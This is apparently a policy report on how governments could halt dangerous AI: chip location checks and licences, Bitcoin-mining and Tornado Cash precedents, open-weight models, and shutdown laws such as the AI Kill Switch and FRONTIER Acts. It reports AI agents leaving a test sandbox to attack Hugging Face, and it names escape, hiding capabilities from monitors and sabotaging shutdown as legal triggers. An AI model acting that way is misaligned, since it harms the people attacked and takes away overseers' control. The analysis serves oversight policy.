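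A register becomes inaccurate when a reseller lies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common smuggling method in which a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. Nvidia says the authorities have found only an insignificant amount of diversion.

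A *location check* would test where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 100*T* kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres of the server.

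A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre. A slow reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be congested.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill does not prescribe a technology. Companies could use location checks, inspect sites or submit sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review.

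This flexibility makes the bill easier to apply to data centres with no internet connection, but sworn statements would be of little use against a shell company willing to lie. The bill also wouldn't let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place.

### Chips that need permission to run

Sastry and colleagues also describe ways to enforce rules through hardware. A chip could limit how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. This would make it hard to combine thousands of chips for a large training run but still allow smaller uses. Another design would require several parties to consent before a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas would be desirable.

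The design most relevant to an emergency is a usage licence. The chip would run only while it held a valid digital licence, renewed by an authorised issuer. To order a halt, the government would tell the issuer to stop renewing. An owner couldn't avoid the halt by disconnecting the chip, because the licence would expire anyway. Each chip would therefore need prior permission to run, as an airline needs a permit to fly, but enforcement wouldn't depend on the operator's obedience.

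If a halt relies on licences expiring, it can't be faster than the longest server failure the chips are built to survive. Suppose licences last 30 days and chips renew when seven days remain, with renewal dates spread evenly. After the issuer stops renewing, every chip runs for at least another week, about half have stopped by day 19, and the last stops on day 30. Daily licences would allow a halt within a day, but a day-long failure of the issuer's servers would also stop every chip. The FAA's database failure in 2023 and Starlink's outage in 2025 suggest that such failures will happen.

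Usage licences would also require new chips, unless a software update could add them to older ones. If computing capacity grew tenfold in the two years after a requirement took effect, chips with the feature would provide about 90% of it. But the older chips would still provide roughly as much capacity as today's entire stock.

MIRI's paper gives hardware mechanisms its lowest grade for readiness, meaning they lack even working prototypes. That seems fair for tamper-resistant usage licences but too low for basic location checks, which Transformer reports developers had demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and in late November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

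### Disputes over feasibility, security and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply. He acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Trade associations also want developers to validate the technology at a global scale first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that validation at that scale requires wide deployment.

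The industry's objection is much weaker now that Nvidia is requiring some customers to use a location tool. Google already tracks AI chips across its own data centres for security, according to two people with knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google controls those data centres and isn't trying to detect cheating by the chips' owner.

A smuggler might extract a chip's secret key and use another device to answer location checks from an approved country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling operation would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. That is a good answer for a measure meant to make smuggling expensive, but it is less reassuring for an emergency halt, because even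 a few hundred hidden chips could run many copies of a dangerous model.

Remote shut-off creates a much greater security risk than a location check, which cannot stop the chip. An attacker who gained control of the shut-off could disable data centres that hospitals or banks depend on. Nvidia made this argument publicly in 2025, when it rejected kill switches in its chips. Requiring several independent parties to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger from a single hacker or corrupt official, but it would slow the response.

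The effect on privacy depends on what the system collects. Knowing that a chip is in Singapore reveals little about the people using it, while monitoring what it computes could expose personal data or commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing, developing methods that protect privacy, and using these controls only where the risk justifies acting before any harm occurs. Those limits would protect ordinary users, but they would also exempt small groups of computers that might be able to run a stolen or downloaded model.

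Foreign customers, such as a company in Malaysia or Brazil, may also object to depending on chips that an official in Washington can disable, and they could buy from Huawei instead. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling compute. If many customers switched, American officials would have a more effective way to disable chips, but it would cover a smaller share of the world's supply.

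In early December 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include location checks in its annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group, puts the chance of at least a couple of the proposed chip measures passing as high as 65%. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before going online.

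## Activities with no central operator, Bitcoin mining and downloadable AI models

A licensing scheme for chips would let governments give instructions to the licence issuer. Bitcoin has no licence issuer or central operator, and an AI model has no central operator once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

Two governments have used strong legal powers against activities with no central operator. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States sanctioned the payment software Tornado Cash in 2022. Most of the targeted activity stopped within weeks, but Bitcoin miners set up again abroad, and Tornado Cash kept running for anyone still willing to use it.

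### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of its record of payments, and *miners* compete to add each new group of payments, called a block. Their machines guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the miner who adds the block collects newly created bitcoins. The *hash rate* is the total number of guesses miners make per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

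Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, so miners went where it was cheap. Many went to China, which had coal and hydroelectric plants. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), using data collected at the University of Cambridge, reported that China had 75.53% of the world's mining in September 2019. By April 2021 its share had fallen to 46%, according to Caixin Global's *US Replaces China as World's Biggest Bitcoin Miner* (2021).

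The Chinese government announced its crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, citing financial risk, and provincial officials carried it out in June. In Sichuan, they told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. Large mining farms were easy to shut down because each used so much power in one place, and officials could have the power company cut them off without the miners' cooperation.

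The global hash rate fell 38% in June, which Rauchs took as a sign that Chinese miners had stopped at about the same time. The data for July and August showed no mining in China.

| Reported share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

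The last column comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Its readings are daily, so they vary more than monthly ones. The lowest was 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June 2021. By 21 December the hash rate was 193.64 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s. Miners worldwide therefore took about six months to replace the capacity China had shut down, partly with machines that their owners had shipped out of China.

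Bitcoin's own rules helped by raising the pay of every miner outside the ban's reach. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the test so that somebody passes it roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are running. Once 38% of the guessing power had gone and the difficulty had adjusted, each remaining machine could expect 1/0.62, or about 1.6, times as many bitcoins as before.

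Other governments also had little reason to copy China's ban. Dozens of aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX because they all feared the same kind of crash, but China's worry about its financial system wasn't widely shared. Some American states passed laws that favoured miners, which may have helped attract them, along with cheap power. The ban partly succeeded if Beijing mainly wanted to get mining out of its own economy, but as an attempt to stop Bitcoin it would have failed by the end of the year.

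### How Chinese mining reappeared

The Cambridge researchers can't see mining machines directly. Most miners join *pools*, which combine their members' guesses and share the winnings. Four pools told the researchers which countries their members appeared to connect from, and the researchers applied those proportions to the global hash rate.

A miner can get around this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a computer in another country. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9.2% of the world's mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining there was growing. The estimate of a 38% fall in June is more reliable, because researchers calculate the global hash rate from how fast miners add blocks, which a VPN doesn't affect.

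In September, recorded mining in China suddenly rose to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.3% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign connections to hide their location. A distant connection costs a miner money because a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing. As the fear of inspections faded, miners seem to have switched to faster connections inside China.

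The published figures support this explanation. They imply that the world total rose from about 121 EH/s in August to about 137 EH/s in September, an increase of 16. If China's total rose by 30, the rest of the world's must have fallen by about 14, when mining outside China was supposed to be expanding. If all 14 EH/s were really in China in August, the country had about 12% of the world's mining that month, although its reported share was zero.

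Some miners carried on in secret. Bob, a miner who gave only his first name, described how in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Miners used VPNs and avoided drawing too much power from any one spot, so that the electricity company wouldn't notice. Others used off-grid electricity. The ban had replaced a number of big, visible farms with many small sites whose owners had practice in hiding, and in a second crackdown the authorities would have had to find them one by one.

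### Tornado Cash and the 2022 sanctions

Unlike a mining farm, which needs lorries and a new electricity supply to relocate, Tornado Cash had no machines of its own to move. It is a *mixer*, a service that hides where money came from, and it runs mainly on Ethereum, another network whose payments are public. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 units of Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), into a pool with other people's deposits, and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves cryptographically that they hold the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which, and withdraws the same amount to a new account. If enough other people are using the pool, an observer can't easily match the deposit to the withdrawal.

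*Smart contracts*, programs stored on Ethereum that run automatically when someone sends them a request, do all this work. The developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that ability in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants (Judge Willett, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, 2024). After that, nobody, including the developers, could alter or remove the pools.

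The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, barring Americans from dealing with it without a licence. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) says that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. No operator could turn off the mixer's pools, so the order worked mainly by frightening users.

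The sanctions deterred most users. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell by about 83%. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, reports a fall of about 72% in transactions. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a drop of more than 90% within a month on each of three networks. The studies use different measures and periods, but all three show a large fall without a shutdown.

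Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 accounts still deposited 47,056.8 ETH, worth $62.59 million at the time, or an average of almost $129,000 per account. The official website was gone, but anyone could send commands directly to the contracts. Sanctions deter people who want to avoid breaking American law, such as Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs in *Van Loon*. He had used the mixer to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort. North Korean hackers were already under sanctions, and Willett noted that the order didn't stop them from withdrawing their money.

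The sanctions might have hurt even these users by driving away the other users who made them hard to trace. Cristodaro and colleagues describe something like a bank run, in which the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months. But Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits were above their earlier level in every Ethereum pool except the largest.

The largest pool holds most of the money, so the total could shrink while the smaller pools grew. But the deposit and withdrawal counts that Cristodaro and colleagues published imply that the Ethereum pools still held about 148,000 ETH in June 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of two-thirds from a little over 200,000 ETH and no later recovery. It is therefore doubtful that the pools drained, although the collapse in new business is well established.

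### Why partial refusal only caused delays

Tornado Cash did depend on outsiders to add its transactions to Ethereum's record. Since late 2022, specialised firms called *builders* have assembled most of the blocks of transactions that make up that record, and they could refuse to include those from Tornado Cash. Ethereum still used miners when OFAC acted in August 2022. Ethermine, the company that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions until then, immediately stopped handling them.

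Refusal works poorly unless it is nearly universal. Suppose that a share *p* of blocks comes from builders who still accept these transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the average wait is

12/*p* seconds.

If the builders of 95% of blocks refuse a transaction, *p* is 0.05 and the wait is four minutes. Every transaction can still go through, whereas if airlines with 95% of a fleet obey a grounding order, only 5% of the aircraft keep flying.

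Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. In August 2023 a federal trial judge upheld OFAC's order, and several large builders then began refusing these transactions. Two builders came to account for over half of the blocks that still included them. This made the system more fragile, because a government with jurisdiction over the few remaining firms could pressure them.

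The response to the ruling also gives some idea of how much a sound legal basis matters. The software did not change that month, but companies that had been unsure whether the order was lawful started to obey it. Because blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees, Brownworth and colleagues think the others refused for philosophical reasons. That may be true of some, but a builder who had never set up a filter would produce the same pattern.

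### The courts and the developers

Six users appealed, and on 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. OFAC had relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett held that property has to be something a person can own. The law didn't cover the unalterable pools because nobody could control them or keep others out, and so nobody could own them. He acknowledged that OFAC's concern about money laundering was legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the statute.

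The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after more than two and a half years. It said it was using its discretion because the case raised novel legal and policy issues, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), government lawyers told the trial court that the dispute was now moot, much as the FAA had argued over the DC-10. Activity hardly recovered after the sanctions ended, so a temporary order, even one that a court finds unlawful, can have a lasting effect on a service that depends on having many users.

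The developers could still be sanctioned and prosecuted. One, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list (OFAC, 2025). In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the charges of laundering and evading sanctions. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that the judge has set a second trial on those charges for 26 April 2027 and hasn't yet decided whether the conviction stands. Prosecutions like these may discourage people from publishing similar software, but they don't affect copies or contracts that already exist.

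Willett's reasoning would not automatically protect AI models. A company that publishes weights normally still claims copyright in them and attaches a licence, so a court might well find that someone owns them.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

A mixer such as Tornado Cash hides money poorly when few people use it, but a downloaded AI model works just as well if everyone else stops using it. However, running a large AI model requires expensive hardware, while using Tornado Cash requires only an ordinary computer.

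The main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights, which engineers also call parameters:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually train models with about 16 bits per parameter. People who only want to run a model can round each parameter to fewer bits, which is called *quantisation*. This saves memory but loses some accuracy. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The table shows what a model of that size needs if each server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total.

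| Bits per parameter | Memory for 1 trillion parameters | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1 |

At 4 bits the model fits in one server, leaving 140 gigabytes for the text it is processing. Real files are somewhat larger because engineers tend to keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits and can run on a powerful desktop computer.

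An eight-chip server costs a few hundred thousand dollars to buy, but customers can rent one by the hour. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens, so a utility looking for data centres would not notice it. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 chips, more than 90 times as many as the server contains.

Whoever runs the server also chooses which safeguards to keep. Anthropic could restore access to Fable 5 with a new classifier because every request passed through systems it controlled. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people with the old one don't have to install it. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

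### Who publishes the leading open models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Besides Moonshot AI, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). American companies such as OpenAI and Google also publish weights, but keep their best models closed.

The best open models trail the best closed ones, probably by months, and the gap varies by task. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the demonstration attack in Amazon's jailbreak report, but Anthropic's small Haiku model did too, which makes that test a poor measure of the gap.

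The gap between closed and downloadable models limits how long halting closed models can be useful. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, and the best downloadable models acquire it in September. Halting the closed model in January would give software companies eight months to fix the flaws it might exploit. From September, the order would restrain only the companies that obey it, while anyone with a suitable server could use the same skill.

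Governments can control future releases more easily than existing copies. Training a model near the frontier takes a large cluster of chips, and perhaps a dozen companies could both do it and want to publish the weights. A government with authority over these companies could stop them with a few orders. Most of the leading publishers are under the Chinese government's authority. China closed its Bitcoin mining farms within weeks, and it could presumably stop a few well-known firms from publishing weights at least as quickly. The United States could order American companies to stop, but it would need China's agreement to go much further.

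### What a government could still stop

A popular AI service is much harder to hide than one server, even if the model behind it is open. Suppose 10 million people use a trillion-parameter model, 2% of them are active at any moment, and one server can handle 100 conversations at once. The service would need 2,000 servers with 16,000 chips, drawing about 20 megawatts. The company that owns it also has to advertise and take payments. Officials could find the company and, if they had a law that applied, order it or its data centre to stop.

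Closing the big services would therefore end most ordinary use of an open model. That would help if the harm grew with the number of users, for example if a chatbot kept giving dangerous medical advice. It would help much less against a group planning a cyberattack. At 100 conversations per server, several hundred agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would fit on fewer than ten servers, or perhaps a few dozen if their long tasks needed more memory. As with Tornado Cash, the people the government most wants to stop are also the most likely to ignore an order.

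Officials could also try to have the model files removed. Most people download weights from a few hosting sites, chiefly Hugging Face, an American company, and these sites can delete a model within minutes. Deletion would keep the model from many people who hadn't yet downloaded it, so it would be much more effective if done quickly.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 shows how little time there may be to act. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement somebody leaked them through a file-sharing network in which users download pieces from one another. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a determined uploader can get past a simple filter.

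China's mining ban gives some reason for optimism that large AI data centres could be shut down. Mining farms were also large and used a lot of power, and China shut them down in about a month. AI data centres would be harder to relocate, because AI servers need elaborate cooling and very fast links between chips, while a mining machine can run in a warehouse with a cheap internet connection. AI chips are also subject to export controls that never applied to mining machines.

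However, the owner of an AI model can move it abroad without moving any hardware. Bitcoin miners had to ship their machines and find new sites, and the global hash rate took six months to recover. Copying a 500-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 67 minutes, and its owner can run it on a rented server in another country the same day. If only one government closed its data centres to an open model, users could move to foreign services as quickly as those services could find spare chips.

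## Laws and bills that would let governments order an AI shutdown

Downloaded models are hard to recall, but most of the strongest models still run on servers owned by a few companies within a government's jurisdiction. Officials need a legal power that applies to the situation to stop one of these models quickly. The European Union and China have laws that let them order a company to withdraw or suspend an AI service. The United States has no such law, but members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 that would create one.

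### Withdrawing a model from the European market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Commission has been able to enforce that chapter since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may tell a provider to comply with the chapter's rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also affects customers who already have the model.

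These measures are formally requests under the article, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

A case would normally go through several steps:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks the provider for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a risk.
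2. If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model itself, through an API or with access to the source code.
3. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise the Commission requests a measure. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment first, but in urgent cases it can act at once and hear the provider afterwards.

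A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much evidence the Commission needs to demand that a model be withdrawn. It can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, although every measure must be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal, since it is the harsher measure.

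Article 93 applies only to the EU market. A provider could comply by blocking users in Europe, which is much easier than checking their nationality, so a European withdrawal probably wouldn't cause a worldwide shutdown like the one in June. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 is of little use against an unreleased model that has escaped from its developer's test environment.

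### Suspending a service in China

China regulates chatbots and similar services through its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The rules cover political content as well as safety, so officials don't have to show that anyone is in danger.

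A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, companies wait for registration before they open a chatbot to the public, so registration is close to prior permission. The regulator therefore has a list of services and some power over the companies that run them, much as an aviation authority does. It can also have Chinese networks block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

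The Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during a developer's internal work, and Article 93 probably wouldn't either. The Chinese government has broader powers for such a case, including the power under a cybersecurity law to restrict network traffic in a region during a major security incident.

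### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

American officials had to repurpose an export rule to order Fable 5 stopped. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's analysis of that order, warns that officials can shut down a leading model on security grounds with no clear legal standard for when they should.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a US House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order AI shutdowns through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

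The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company that operates such a system has duties under the bill if it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

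If the revenue test is read literally and each model counts as a separate system, a developer's newest model would be outside the bill until at least the January after its release. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. A court might instead count a company's revenue from all its large models, which is surely closer to what Lieu and Moran intended. The secretary could also settle the question by regulation, since the bill requires updated definitions within 90 days of becoming law and every year after.

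The bill would not cover some risky operators, however it is interpreted. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, for example, would be unlikely to earn $500 million from the model it licensed. The bill would probably also not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download, because it provides no hosted service.

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

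- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The last option could matter a great deal to a hospital or bank whose software relies on the model.

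The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which suggests that this omission is serious. CISA could require drills when it writes the regulations.

### Ordering a shutdown under the bill

The secretary may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a *covered incident* has occurred. The bill defines this as any of four events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses):

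- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- there is a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include removing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

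Officials could therefore issue an order after concealment or loss of control, even if there were no deaths or financial losses. But one of the events must already have happened, so a company's warning that its next model might be able to evade monitoring would not justify an order.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary might first order a company to disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, and according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check, inspecting the site if necessary.

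A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, the same period airlines had after the 737 MAX order.

An order would have no end date, and the secretary wouldn't have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. Lutnick's letter had the same fault, and members of Congress were still asking him for his criteria six days later.

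The maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The higher penalty would soon ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company with $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, could afford to pay it while fighting the order. Unlike an airline that defies a grounding, an AI company has no operating certificate to lose. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the bill.

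### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Lieu has used the break-in by OpenAI's agents to argue for the bill. He says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced closed-weight models are "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. But it's doubtful that the bill would have applied to the break-in.

OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, so it could argue that the whole incident took place within "structured testing" and was exempt. The government could reply that the test ended once the activity left the sandbox, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. The government's reading is better, since an exemption for tests makes little sense once an outsider is under attack. But the bill does not define "other structured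 testing", which would have given OpenAI's lawyers room to argue for the exemption.

The government would then have had to identify a covered incident. The agents had not sabotaged a shutdown instruction, because OpenAI had given none, and nobody had died. Loss of control is the most plausible category, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, but even this is open to dispute. Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist at the R Street Institute, told Reason that the system had been "directed to do something, and then did it". On his account, OpenAI set the goal and was surprised only by the method.

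The bill also might not cover the agents' models. OpenAI easily passes the revenue test as a company, but the agents ran on experimental models. If that test applies to each system separately, the bill would not cover a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, however dangerous it was.

The fit may be poor because Lieu had a text ready before the news broke. The copy of the bill on his website is time-stamped 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. This timing also weakens the complaint, reported in Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

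A better definition would have saved little time in July, because OpenAI began shutting the agents down on the day it recognised them. The bill would give a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the agents were off long before that deadline would have passed.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The other bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Most of it concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power.

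Section 8 applies to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or begun to train a *frontier model* using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It covers development and internal use as well as sales to customers, so an order could stop a training run or an unreleased model inside a developer's own data centre, which Lutnick's export letter did not do.

Cheaper computing would also affect the two bills' size limits differently. If the price of an operation halves, a developer needs twice as many operations to reach the Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit. The FRONTIER Act's limit would stay at the same number of operations, so more developers would reach it, although officials could raise it.

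The secretary must find that an *imminent catastrophic risk* exists. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

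The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent body to assess them continuously. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. Suppose an order arrives on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until that day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide, and must show "adequate evidence", a phrase also used in the NRC's rules for reactors. The order lapses on 15 April at the latest.

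To keep the model off after that, the secretary needs a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer has met them or the risk has passed.

These rules would have avoided much of the confusion in June, but apart from certain constitutional claims, they bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode without a judge considering whether it was lawful. If the secretary let the order lapse without issuing a final one, the text seems to leave no ordinary route to court. The judges in the DC-10 case ruled after the ban had ended because such short orders would otherwise escape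 review.

A federal trial court in Washington could overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives would probably take the threat of prison more seriously than the fines, which a rich company might treat as a business expense.

An order under the bill binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them, which would probably include a cloud company hosting the model. The order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But a stranger who had already downloaded the weights would be hard to describe as acting in concert with the developer, so the order might cover that person's copy without binding that person.

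The FRONTIER Act would have covered OpenAI's agents more clearly than the Kill Switch Act, because it applies to internal use and its emergency power has no exception for testing. The harm requirement would have been harder to meet, since the secretary would have had to find that the agents posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Agents capable of breaking into one company might have gone on to break into hospitals, but officials would have needed some evidence of that.

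### How the triggers compare with the FAA's

| | What officials must find | Internal use covered? | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | A safety emergency in air commerce that requires immediate action | Not applicable | When the FAA withdraws it |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Mostly not | No fixed date |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Doubtful | No fixed date |
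| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order (renewable) |

The FAA's test is much looser than those in the two bills. Elwell did not have to show a minimum number of deaths or a particular kind of fault to ground the 737 MAX. Tests like the ones in the bills would probably still have let him do it, because the Lion Air crash alone killed far more than ten people, and another crash of a full airliner would have killed more than 50.

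The harder cases are those in which no accident has happened yet. The FAA can act when an inspector finds a crack in an engine mounting because engineers broadly agree on what such a crack can do. AI researchers have no similar agreement about what a jailbreak or a deceptive answer in a test means for the chance of a disaster. This lack of agreement makes a vague emergency power more dangerous, since officials could use it to act on almost any worry, but a precise power may not cover the incident that actually happens.

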